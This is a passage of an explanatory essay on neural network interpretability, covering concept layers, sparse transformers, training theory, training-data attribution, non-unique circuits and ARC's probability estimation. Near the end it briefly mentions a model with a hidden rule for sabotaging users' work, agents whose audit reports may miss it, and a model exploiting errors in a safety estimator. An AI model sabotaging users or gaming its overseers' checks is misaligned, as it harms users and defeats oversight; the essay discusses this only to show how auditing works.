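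The label on a concept can still be incomplete. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a number labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, a problem called *concept leakage*. The score for "sports" still correctly predicts the effect of changing that number, so changing it and checking the output would not by itself reveal the leak.

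A fixed list of concepts also cannot cover everything in a text or an image. Later versions for generative models add an unlabelled channel for the remaining information. They include a loss term that pushes this channel to be perpendicular to the labelled concepts, because otherwise the network could send information about those concepts through it.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A developer can also restrict a network's connections without choosing its concepts in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each neuron has few connections, the network cannot easily spread one concept over many places, so training favours simpler arrangements.

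After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. All the weights could be nonzero at the start of training, and the number allowed then fell gradually to its target. The researchers also allowed only about one in four of each component's activations to be nonzero.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested how readable they were with 20 simple tasks that had two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so it was necessary as well as sufficient.

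The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it to produce the matching mark.

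Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Understanding the parts let the researchers predict a failure on unusual inputs, which a rule of thumb learned from short lists would have missed.

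These are favourable cases, because the researchers chose the three circuits for looking simple. They interpreted the circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. Only some of the nodes had a single meaning on all the training data.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial share of the nonzero ones have an understandable role, far more than in a dense model. This is unusually close to Lipton's definition of decomposability, which requires every parameter to have a meaning. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, but the share among the nonzero weights is the better measure. If zeros count, a network in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero scores at least 99.9% even if nobody understands any of its connections.

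For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best dense models.

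They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, using small translators called *bridges* that convert one model's activations into the other's. A person could then read the sparse model as a stand-in for the dense one. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model has to pass the same faithfulness tests as a transcoder.

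### A language model with a concept layer

Concept bottlenecks have scaled further. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. Madsen and colleagues first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merging those with similar meanings. They then trained another model to label passages with these concepts and ran it on more than a trillion tokens of text.

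The score for each possible output token is a sum:

score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

For example, a score of 4 for the word "goal" might consist of 3 from a football concept, 0.5 from a concept for news reports and 0.5 from the remainder. Switching off the football concept would then lower the score by exactly 3. A sparse autoencoder does not guarantee this, because the original network does not use the autoencoder's features to compute its output.

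Steerling can also score input tokens by replacing them with a mask and measuring how the output changes. It is a *diffusion* language model, trained to fill in randomly masked tokens, so this avoids occlusion's weakness of giving a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. For any output, the system can also retrieve similar passages from the training data, although Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output.

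On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark scores were within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison cannot isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in training and design. For better evidence, the team trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made these models slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. The layer accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the team expects this to fall below 1% in the largest models.

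Only the last step becomes readable, though. The transformer below the concept layer was not trained to have meaningful neurons or sparse connections, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Someone who sees that the football concept contributed 3 to the score still has to study the neurons or features underneath to learn how the model decided that the text was about football.

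## Algorithmic transparency: what is understood about training

Even when developers build readable parts into a network, they still depend on a training procedure that researchers discovered largely by trial and error. Algorithmic transparency means understanding how a model's training procedure works, and this understanding is most complete for linear regression.

### What linear regression guarantees

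Linear regression finds the weighted sum with the lowest average squared error. Its loss is *convex*, which means a straight line between any two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface. A convex surface has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, so small enough downhill steps lead to the lowest loss from any starting point.

The largest step size that works depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The one-weight model in the first section had to output 6 when x = 2, so its loss was (2w − 6)², which has a curvature of 8 everywhere. Each step multiplies the distance from the best weight, w = 3, by 1 − 8 × the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the distance shrinks from 2 to 0.4 and then to 0.08. With a step size of 0.3, the factor is −1.4, so w overshoots 3 by more each time. Training converges if the step size is below 2 divided by the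 largest curvature, which is 2/8 = 0.25 for this model.

The solution is unique if no input is redundant. Suppose the right answer is 2 × x1, and x2 equals x1 in every training example. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then fit equally well, but they give different outputs when x1 and x2 differ. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), because the loss has the same slope with respect to both weights at every step.

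The guarantees that Lipton valued concern only the fit to the training data. A lender can be sure that retraining a linear model on next year's loans will converge, but not that the model will predict repayments well, which also depends on whether later loans resemble those in the training data.

### Many solutions with the same loss

Suppose someone trains a network with two hidden neurons to output x1 + x2, capped at 1, using only non-negative inputs. Network B fits the data perfectly. So does network A, if the second neuron's weights and bias are all 0. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between these two settings would fit perfectly too. Averaging the weights and biases gives

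0.5 − 0.5 × ReLU(0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.5)

This outputs 0.5 at both (0, 0), where the answer is 0, and (1, 0), where the answer is 1. The loss is therefore not convex, so the guarantee for linear regression does not apply.

Each network can also be written with infinitely many sets of weights. For any positive c, ReLU(cz)/c = ReLU(z), so doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the network's output the same for every input. For example, 1 − 0.5 × ReLU(2 − 2x1 − 2x2) is equivalent to A. But A and B give different outputs when x1 + x2 is negative, and the loss alone cannot determine which of them training will find.

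Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks could learn random labels for their training photographs almost perfectly. With the true labels, the same kinds of network also did well on new images, so a good fit to the training data doesn't explain good results on new data. Classical theory guarantees such results by limiting what a model can fit, but its guarantees didn't cover these networks because they could fit almost anything. The explanation had to involve the data and the path that training takes.

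Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in details such as the random starting weights. The models scored about equally on ordinary test data but behaved differently in tests closer to real use, such as tests on medical images from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The paper used the term *underspecification* for this situation, in which training can reach any of several solutions that perform about equally well on ordinary test data.

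Training runs do not always diverge like this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. Researchers do not yet know how widely this kind of agreement holds.

### Very wide networks

The clearest convergence result for networks concerns very wide ones. Close to its starting weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately

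f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ is the list of current weights and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. This expression is linear in the weights but not in the input. With a common choice of starting scale, the approximation gets better as the layers get wider, and in the limit it holds throughout training.

Each neuron in a wide network needs to change only slightly for the output to change substantially. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and the output is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by 0.01. If every activation changes by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

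With squared error, training then becomes a form of linear regression, and theorists can calculate the function it will reach. The result depends on the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how similar two inputs are by multiplying their gradients together:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

If two inputs have a large positive kernel value, learning to raise the output on one also raises it on the other.

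But a network in this limit learns no new features, because its hidden activations barely change. Real networks do learn features, and the theory often overestimates how much data they need. Dividing the output by the width instead of its square root makes the weights move further, even in an infinitely wide network. Theorists call training with this scaling the "rich" regime and training with the square-root scaling the "lazy" regime.

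Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. When the output was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Whether hidden neurons pick up the structure of a task can therefore depend on one scaling factor, whose effect on the neurons can't be seen in the final loss. So far, theorists can solve the rich regime, in which hidden neurons do pick up this structure, only in special cases.

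### Which solution training tends to reach

In the regression with a duplicated input, training from zero found the solution with the smallest weights, although the loss did not require it. This is an example of *implicit bias*, a tendency of the training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others. Another example is that networks with the ReLUs removed tend to learn the strongest patterns in the data first, especially if their starting weights are small.

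For ReLU networks, part of the answer follows from the rescaling rule. When training takes very small steps, the sum of the squares of each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias, minus the square of its output weight, stays constant. This quantity is 3 − 1 = 2 for A and 12 − 0.25 = 11.75 for the version with doubled incoming weights. The starting weights therefore determine which version of A training can reach.

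*Weight decay*, a common addition to training, adds a small penalty on the squares of the weights. With an extremely small penalty and a very long run, training first fits the data and then reduces the sum of squares as far as it can while keeping the fit. Rescaling A's neuron can lower its sum to a minimum of about 4.5, including the constant 1 in its output. The minimum for B is about 6.3. Weight decay therefore favours A over B, which predicts an output of −1 at (−1, 0). However, this compares only two solutions, and training that has settled near B may have no path to A along which the penalised loss keeps falling.

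Theorists have worked out the implicit bias precisely only in settings like these. Many researchers believe that deep networks generally tend towards simple functions, but Simon and colleagues list the right measure of simplicity as an open problem.

### The edge of stability

If the step size must stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature, then the largest curvature must stay below 2 divided by the step size. A deep network's curvature changes as its weights move. When researchers train typical networks on all the examples at once, the largest curvature unexpectedly rises to about this limit and then stays near it. This is called the *edge of stability*.

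In linear regression, the weights would swing ever more widely once the curvature exceeded the limit set by the step size. In a neural network, the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. For several training methods, theorists can now closely predict the whole path of a realistic network's weights by modelling it as smooth downhill movement with a penalty on curvature. The step size therefore affects both which solution training finds and how quickly.

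This result mostly covers training on the full dataset at every step, whereas large models are trained on small random batches. Nobody has explained quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks, or knows how the pressure towards flat regions affects what these networks learn.

### Scaling laws

*Scaling laws* are the best-known forecasts about training. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Developers can fit this curve to small models to estimate a large model's loss before building it.

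Researchers measure the exponents, and no theory can yet reliably derive them from the data and the architecture, although many explanations have been proposed. Predicting a model's loss is also not enough to predict what it will have learned. Two language models could have the same average loss even if one is better at chemistry and the other at French.

Theory has been more useful for choosing training settings. The best step size normally shrinks as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at full scale. The *maximal update parameterization*, which came out of the work on infinitely wide networks, rescales the settings so that the best step size stays nearly constant as width changes. Developers can then find it on a small model and reuse it on the large one. The supporting theory is about infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well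 at practical sizes.

### Influence functions

None of these results connects a model's behaviour to particular training examples. *Training-data attribution* tries to do this. Someone who finds a chatbot repeating a false claim could use it to look for the documents responsible. The most direct test is to retrain the model without a document and see what changes, but this takes a full training run for each document. *Influence functions* estimate the result from a model that has already been trained:

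change in loss on q ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example to remove, q is the test case, N is the number of training examples, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. H is the *Hessian*, a table of the curvatures of the average training loss. The product H⁻¹∇L(z), divided by N, estimates how far the weights would move without z. Multiplying by ∇L(q) converts that movement into a change in the loss on q. The inverse is needed because one example can move the weights further in directions where the loss curves less.

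Suppose a model always outputs the same number w and is trained with squared error on 100 numbers that average 3. The best w is 3. If one of the numbers is 13, the gradient of its loss is 2 × (3 − 13) = −20. The second derivative of the loss, H, is 2, so removing that number should change w by −20/(100 × 2) = −0.1. Retraining without it would change w by −0.101. For a test case whose right answer is 5, the gradient is −4, so the predicted rise in loss is −4 × −0.1 = 0.4, and the actual rise is 0.414.

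The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the surface curves upwards in every direction. Network A violates this assumption because rescaling its neuron leaves the loss at 0. The curvature in that direction is therefore 0, and H has no inverse. Developers also rarely train large networks all the way to a minimum.

Researchers usually get around this by adding a small amount to every curvature. They also have to approximate H, which would have a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. One approximation, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately. These changes affect what the result means. Dai, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) that influence functions in networks estimate how the trained model would respond if an example counted for more, rather than what retraining without it would produce.

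Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using EK-FAC. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that influence in that study depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning. In a later study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases. The rankings may still be correct, since a model may learn a fact from documents that never state it outright. Only retraining can show which documents affected what the model learned.

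### Exact influence and its cost

The strongest results so far come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which avoids the Hessian. It works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how a small change in each training example's weight would affect the final loss on a test case. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random sets of training examples and retraining.

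| Model, with 1% of the data removed | Correlation for MAGIC | Correlation for earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained on small photographs | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions | 0.97 | no better than chance |

These figures show that the earlier approximations can fail badly, but the effects of the data are predictable. The predictions got worse as the share of data removed rose to 20%, because the method assumes that effects add up linearly.

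MAGIC also keeps the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so it predicts what would have happened to one particular model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that when these vary, the same dataset can produce different models, and the data cannot explain the differences. A developer who plans to retrain with a new random start needs predictions averaged over many starts.

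Park, Georgiev and colleagues write in *TRAK* that users previously had to choose between methods that needed little compute but often failed on neural networks and accurate methods that required thousands of trained models. MAGIC needs only one model, but each test case takes three to five times as much compute as training that model. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data. If it does not, one remedy is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, which leaves out the effect of the data used before that point. The language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, so they do not show that MAGIC works for training a large model from scratch.

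*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed when there are many test cases. A single backward pass can compute the influences for a weighted combination of cases, and a few well-chosen combinations can be enough to estimate the influences for every case. The paper's two methods did better than the alternatives on an image network and on a 92-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories.

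### What the cheaper methods find

The approximate methods can still identify groups of examples that matter. Dai and colleagues used EK-FAC to study how small language models learn 15 rules of English grammar. For each rule, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training text. They then retrained the models without those 60,000 sentences.

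Removing the chosen sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 grammar rules in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other rule by only 0.3. This is good evidence that the scores identify useful training data, though it does not show that the score of any single sentence is accurate.

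Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring sentences contained the construction or fact the model had learned. They trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences that contained that construction or fact. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed.

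For phrases such as "there are few", the best method reached 86%. For reflexives such as "himself", it reached only 30%, while a keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the best results were 35% and 26%, depending on the training text. With one of the methods, 66% of the top sentences for facts in Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Some of these sentences may have helped the model, but someone looking for the source of a claim would often find the wrong sentence. The rankings also compared the right answer with a wrong one, which a user who doesn't know the right answer can't do.

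### Repeated facts and forgotten examples

Tracing a fact to the training documents that taught it is harder when many documents contain that fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. When only one document contained each fact, the method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and the success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

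The usual loss for language models is part of the cause. If a model gives the right token a probability p, the gradient for that token contains the factor 1 − p. At p = 0.99, this factor cuts the gradient by 99%, even if the token states the fact in question. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and, for some methods, also counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. They then tested the scores on a separate set of facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy fell by 30% with the original EK-FAC scores and by 46% with the improved ones. For TRAK, it fell by 8% and 40%.

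Better scores cannot solve the problem of repetition. If 50 documents contain the same fact, retraining without any one of them may change nothing, in which case the correct score for each is near 0. Only removing the whole group reveals the effect, as with occlusion in network A.

A single example may also have no measurable effect by the end of training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of a small GPT-2 model from scratch. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for some of the models. Runs with the same random seed were identical up to that point. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a particular passage predicted it better than models that had seen a different one in its place, but by the final step there was no detectable difference.

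The weights still ended up far from those of the unchanged run, at 44% of the usual distance between models with different seeds. A large change in the weights can therefore have hardly any effect on behaviour. The experiment could have missed a small remaining effect, and it tested only a passage seen once, early in training. The effect of a passage seen near the end would have had less time to fade.

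### Forecasts about models nobody has trained yet

Understanding training also allows predictions about networks that do not exist yet, while the other three goals all concern an existing network. A developer can estimate the loss of a larger model, choose its step size in advance, or predict how a model would have turned out without certain data. These predictions can prevent a wasted training run, which no explanation of the finished model can do. For this reason, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that training-data attribution should be judged by how much it improves decisions about training. It also warns that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next.

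None of this explains why a model produced a particular output. The theory that Simon and colleagues describe mainly concerns averages over many weights and examples, and they expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. A linear model with 100,000 inputs can fully meet the standard for convergence and uniqueness, but the proof would not explain why the model rejected a particular loan application. Training-data attribution comes closer because it starts from one output. But even a perfect list of the past loans that most affected the decision would not show which entries on the form counted against the applicant, or how the model combined them.

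## Why a complete explanation may be impossible or not unique

Each method described so far explains part of a network, such as one output, one neuron or one aspect of training. A complete explanation would cover everything the network computes. Even with better tools, several incompatible explanations might pass the same tests, finding the right one might take too much computation, and the explanation might be too long for a person to read.

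### Several circuits that pass the same test

A standard test for circuits can fail to single out one circuit. The test switches off everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the output stays the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network in which two hidden neurons, P and Q, each copy a binary input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. With Q off, P still carries the input to the output, so "P alone" passes. "Q alone" and "P and Q together" also pass.

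Choosing the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out the correct description, which is the pair, and doesn't decide between P and Q. Someone who believes that P alone is the circuit will expect the behaviour to stop when P is turned off, but Q will still produce it.

Another experiment can distinguish these explanations. If a researcher sets P to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but "Q alone" predicts 0. Setting Q to 1 instead rules out "P alone" in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both P and Q predicts both results.

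An explanation is *identifiable* if the available evidence singles it out. More experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit the evidence perfectly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between those explanations, because a backup component may matter only in certain contexts. Researchers have found that language models can compensate when a component is ablated, and they call this compensation the hydra effect.

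Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are unique in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and many incompatible ones remained even among the smallest. A single circuit could also be interpreted in several ways. For example, a neuron that is on only when both of its inputs are on computes "and" if "on" means "true" for both inputs and the output, but computes "or" if "on" means "false" for all three.

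They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested each match with *interchange interventions*, which copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Several algorithms could pass this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network. Some explanations also fitted networks with random weights.

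These networks were tiny. A large network allows many more experiments but also has many more possible circuits, so it is unclear whether the problem gets better or worse with size. Researchers can still conclude that a network runs one particular algorithm, but they need evidence that rules out the others. Agreeing on what a circuit is would also help. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers need a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of.

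### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look significant.

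*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the simplest cases. In others, the result for the trained network is much better than chance, but a random network does about as well.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks. If B is the number of random networks and m is the number that score at least as well as the trained one, then

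p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold if none of them does as well as the trained network.

The paper applied this test to linear probes on two small language models, BERT and Pythia-160m, with 100 random networks for each task.

| What the probe predicts | Against a simple baseline | Against random networks |
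|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does much better | No layer does significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place (Pythia) | Even the input embeddings do much better | The final layers do significantly better |

Random networks do well because the input already contains much of the information. A probe can often tell that "the" is an article from the token alone, and some of that information survives random layers. For place names, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings. A probe on those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe after the random layers still explained about 38%. In the film-review result, the probe gives no good evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment,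 though BERT may still have done so.

Researchers can use different comparisons for different questions, such as randomising one block of layers to test what that block contributes, or shuffling the labels to test whether the probe would find a pattern even in random labels. Several of these checks need no retraining and at most one run of the model, so they are practical even for large models.

Comparing a trained network with random ones does not solve the problem of P and Q, because the trained network could beat every random one and still have several circuits that fit equally well. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measured error. If several explanations do equally well, it recommends reporting all of them, along with the uncertainty from using limited data. Researchers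 can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers will be able to see which questions they chose.

### Finding the smallest change that flips an output

Even when a question has one correct answer, finding it may take too much computation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares linear models, decision trees and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, by how hard it is to answer questions about their outputs. One question is how few inputs would have to change to flip the output.

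For a linear model, it is easy to find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home and 2 for a long credit history, subtracts 3 for a missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 5. An applicant with only a steady job and a missed payment has 1 point. Owning a home would add 3, having no missed payment would add 3, and a long credit history would add 2. No single change is enough, but the two largest bring the total to 7, so the applicant needs two changes. With 1,000 inputs, a computer can still sort the possible gains and add them, largest first, until the total reaches the threshold.

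In a network, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so this shortcut fails. Suppose a museum wants to station as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, with a guard on at least one end of every corridor. We can represent this problem as a network with one input per junction, which is 1 if there is a guard and 0 if not. For a corridor between junctions u and v, a hidden neuron computes ReLU(1 − u − v), the same function as the hidden neuron in network A. It outputs 1 if neither end has a guard and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "yes" if all the hidden neurons output 0.

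In a museum with five junctions in a row, joined by four corridors, all four neurons output 1 when there are no guards, so the answer is "no". A guard at junction 2, 3 or 4 would turn off two neurons, so these changes look equally good. But starting with junction 3 leaves a corridor unguarded at each end, so the museum needs three guards in total, while guards at 2 and 4 would have been enough. Ranking the inputs one at a time therefore cannot be relied on to find the smallest change, even in this tiny network.

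A method that quickly found the smallest change for any network would also quickly solve the guard problem for any museum. Computer scientists call the guard problem *vertex cover* and have proved that it is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Barceló and colleagues used vertex cover to prove that finding the smallest change for networks is NP-complete too. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 inputs out of 100.

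They also studied *sufficient reasons*, sets of inputs that guarantee the answer whatever the other inputs are. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee the answer? | Fast | Fast | As hard as NP-complete problems |
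| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Believed to be harder still |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Fast | Very hard to count exactly | Very hard to count exactly |

Every question is harder to answer for networks than for decision trees, but whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. A fast method for approximate counting exists for linear models, but probably not for networks. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, finding the smallest change is harder for a certain class of 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones.

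Finding circuits has similar limits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies basic questions such as which parts of a network are enough to produce its behaviour, and proves that many of them are infeasible to answer in general, even approximately.

### Hard in the worst case

A proof of worst-case hardness shows only that some networks are hard to explain, and those may be unlike the ones developers train. The guard problem, for example, is easy when the corridors are in a row. A planner can start at one end, put a guard at the far end of the first unguarded corridor, and repeat. Even on a complicated map, the time needed grows only in proportion to the map's size if the number of guards is small and fixed. Trained networks may have similarly helpful structure. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they studied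 only the worst case, and suggest looking for the properties that make a model hard to explain in practice.

An explanation can also be useful without a guarantee that it is the best one. If a search finds two changes that would together get a loan approved, running the network once with both changes can confirm that they work, even if nobody has ruled out that a single change would be enough. A sufficient reason is harder to check, because every combination of values for the other inputs must give the same output. With 50 other yes-or-no inputs, there are more than a quadrillion combinations.

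These results are a stronger argument against expecting guaranteed answers for every network than against trying to explain a particular one. But they don't show that trained networks are easy to explain, and some researchers still want guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, proposes a way to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

### Too long to read

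A correct explanation could still be too long. Language models store facts about geography, novels, medicine and programming, and a complete description would have to list many of them separately because they can't be worked out from one another. Knowing the capital of France, for example, doesn't help with the capital of Peru. If a model had 10 million facts and rules of thumb, and each took 15 words to describe, the description would be 150 million words long. Reading it at 250 words a minute would be a full-time job for about five years. It would also have to cover how the items interact, and there are about 50 trillion pairs.

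Whether a network has a short, complete explanation depends on what it has learned. A network that could only add numbers might have one, even if it had billions of weights. Nobody knows how much of a large language model consists of general procedures and how much is separate facts and rules. Even a short explanation can be hard to use. People can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, according to studies cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

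A long explanation can still be useful if people can search it, as they would an encyclopaedia, without reading all of it. AI agents could also do much of the reading, and they have already described neurons in a Qwen model. Cammarata wants agents to test explanations of neurons and circuits on a large scale.

Using agents to explain a network seems promising for specific questions. If someone asks which neurons a model uses to recall a fact, an agent can name them and a researcher can check by ablating them. It is harder to trust an agent that reports no sign of a hidden rule for sabotaging users' work, because the report is reliable only if the agent searched everywhere and would have recognised the rule. To test the agents, researchers could plant such a rule and see whether they find it. Researchers could also give the agents a random network and see whether they describe it just as confidently.

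Other researchers no longer aim for a complete explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them.

### Estimating behaviour without a readable explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests, is trying to avoid the need for a readable explanation. It wants to use a network's structure to calculate how often the network will behave in a given way, without a person having to understand the calculation.

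In network A, for example, if x1 and x2 are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the hidden neuron's input, 1 − x1 − x2, follows a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 2. A standard formula gives the neuron's average output as about 1.20, so A's average output is 1 − 1.20 = −0.20. Estimating A's average output by running it on 10,000 random inputs instead would typically give an error of about 0.01. In deeper networks, the activations no longer follow bell curves, so the calculation has to approximate how they vary together.

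A network's structure matters most for rare events, as an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one disaster. But if the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, a few million samples per condition are enough to estimate each probability, and multiplying the three gives the probability of a disaster. This estimate is only as reliable as the evidence for independence, because if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million and multiplying would underestimate it by a factor of a trillion.

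ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a version for networks with random weights. For any architecture and level of precision, some method based on the network's structure should do at least as well, on average, as running the network on random inputs. This does not contradict the result that counting is hard for networks, because the method only has to match sampling on average, and sampling is poor at estimating very small probabilities.

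ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for wide MLPs with random weights, and has launched a contest to improve on it. It has also developed methods that are competitive with sampling on several other random mathematical problems, such as counting the solutions to random logic puzzles.

ARC ultimately wants to apply its estimator to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. It plans to track the structure that training adds and record it as "advice" for the estimator. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* describes the aim of learning this advice alongside the network, within the same computing budget as training. Developers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the model to lower it, without waiting for a failure in testing.

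Much of this plan is still missing. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of a "mechanistic" estimate. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour will resemble observed behaviour. ARC also needs a way to handle realistic inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, and a mathematical definition of the behaviour it wants. The estimator would have to stay accurate even as training pushed the model to exploit the estimator's errors.

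The argument from length also applies to the advice, because if a model has learned millions of separate facts and rules, the advice may have to cover many of them. A computer can use advice that no person could read, so the limit would be computing time rather than human attention. But developers could not learn what causes a failure from an estimate that the model will fail once in a million conversations.

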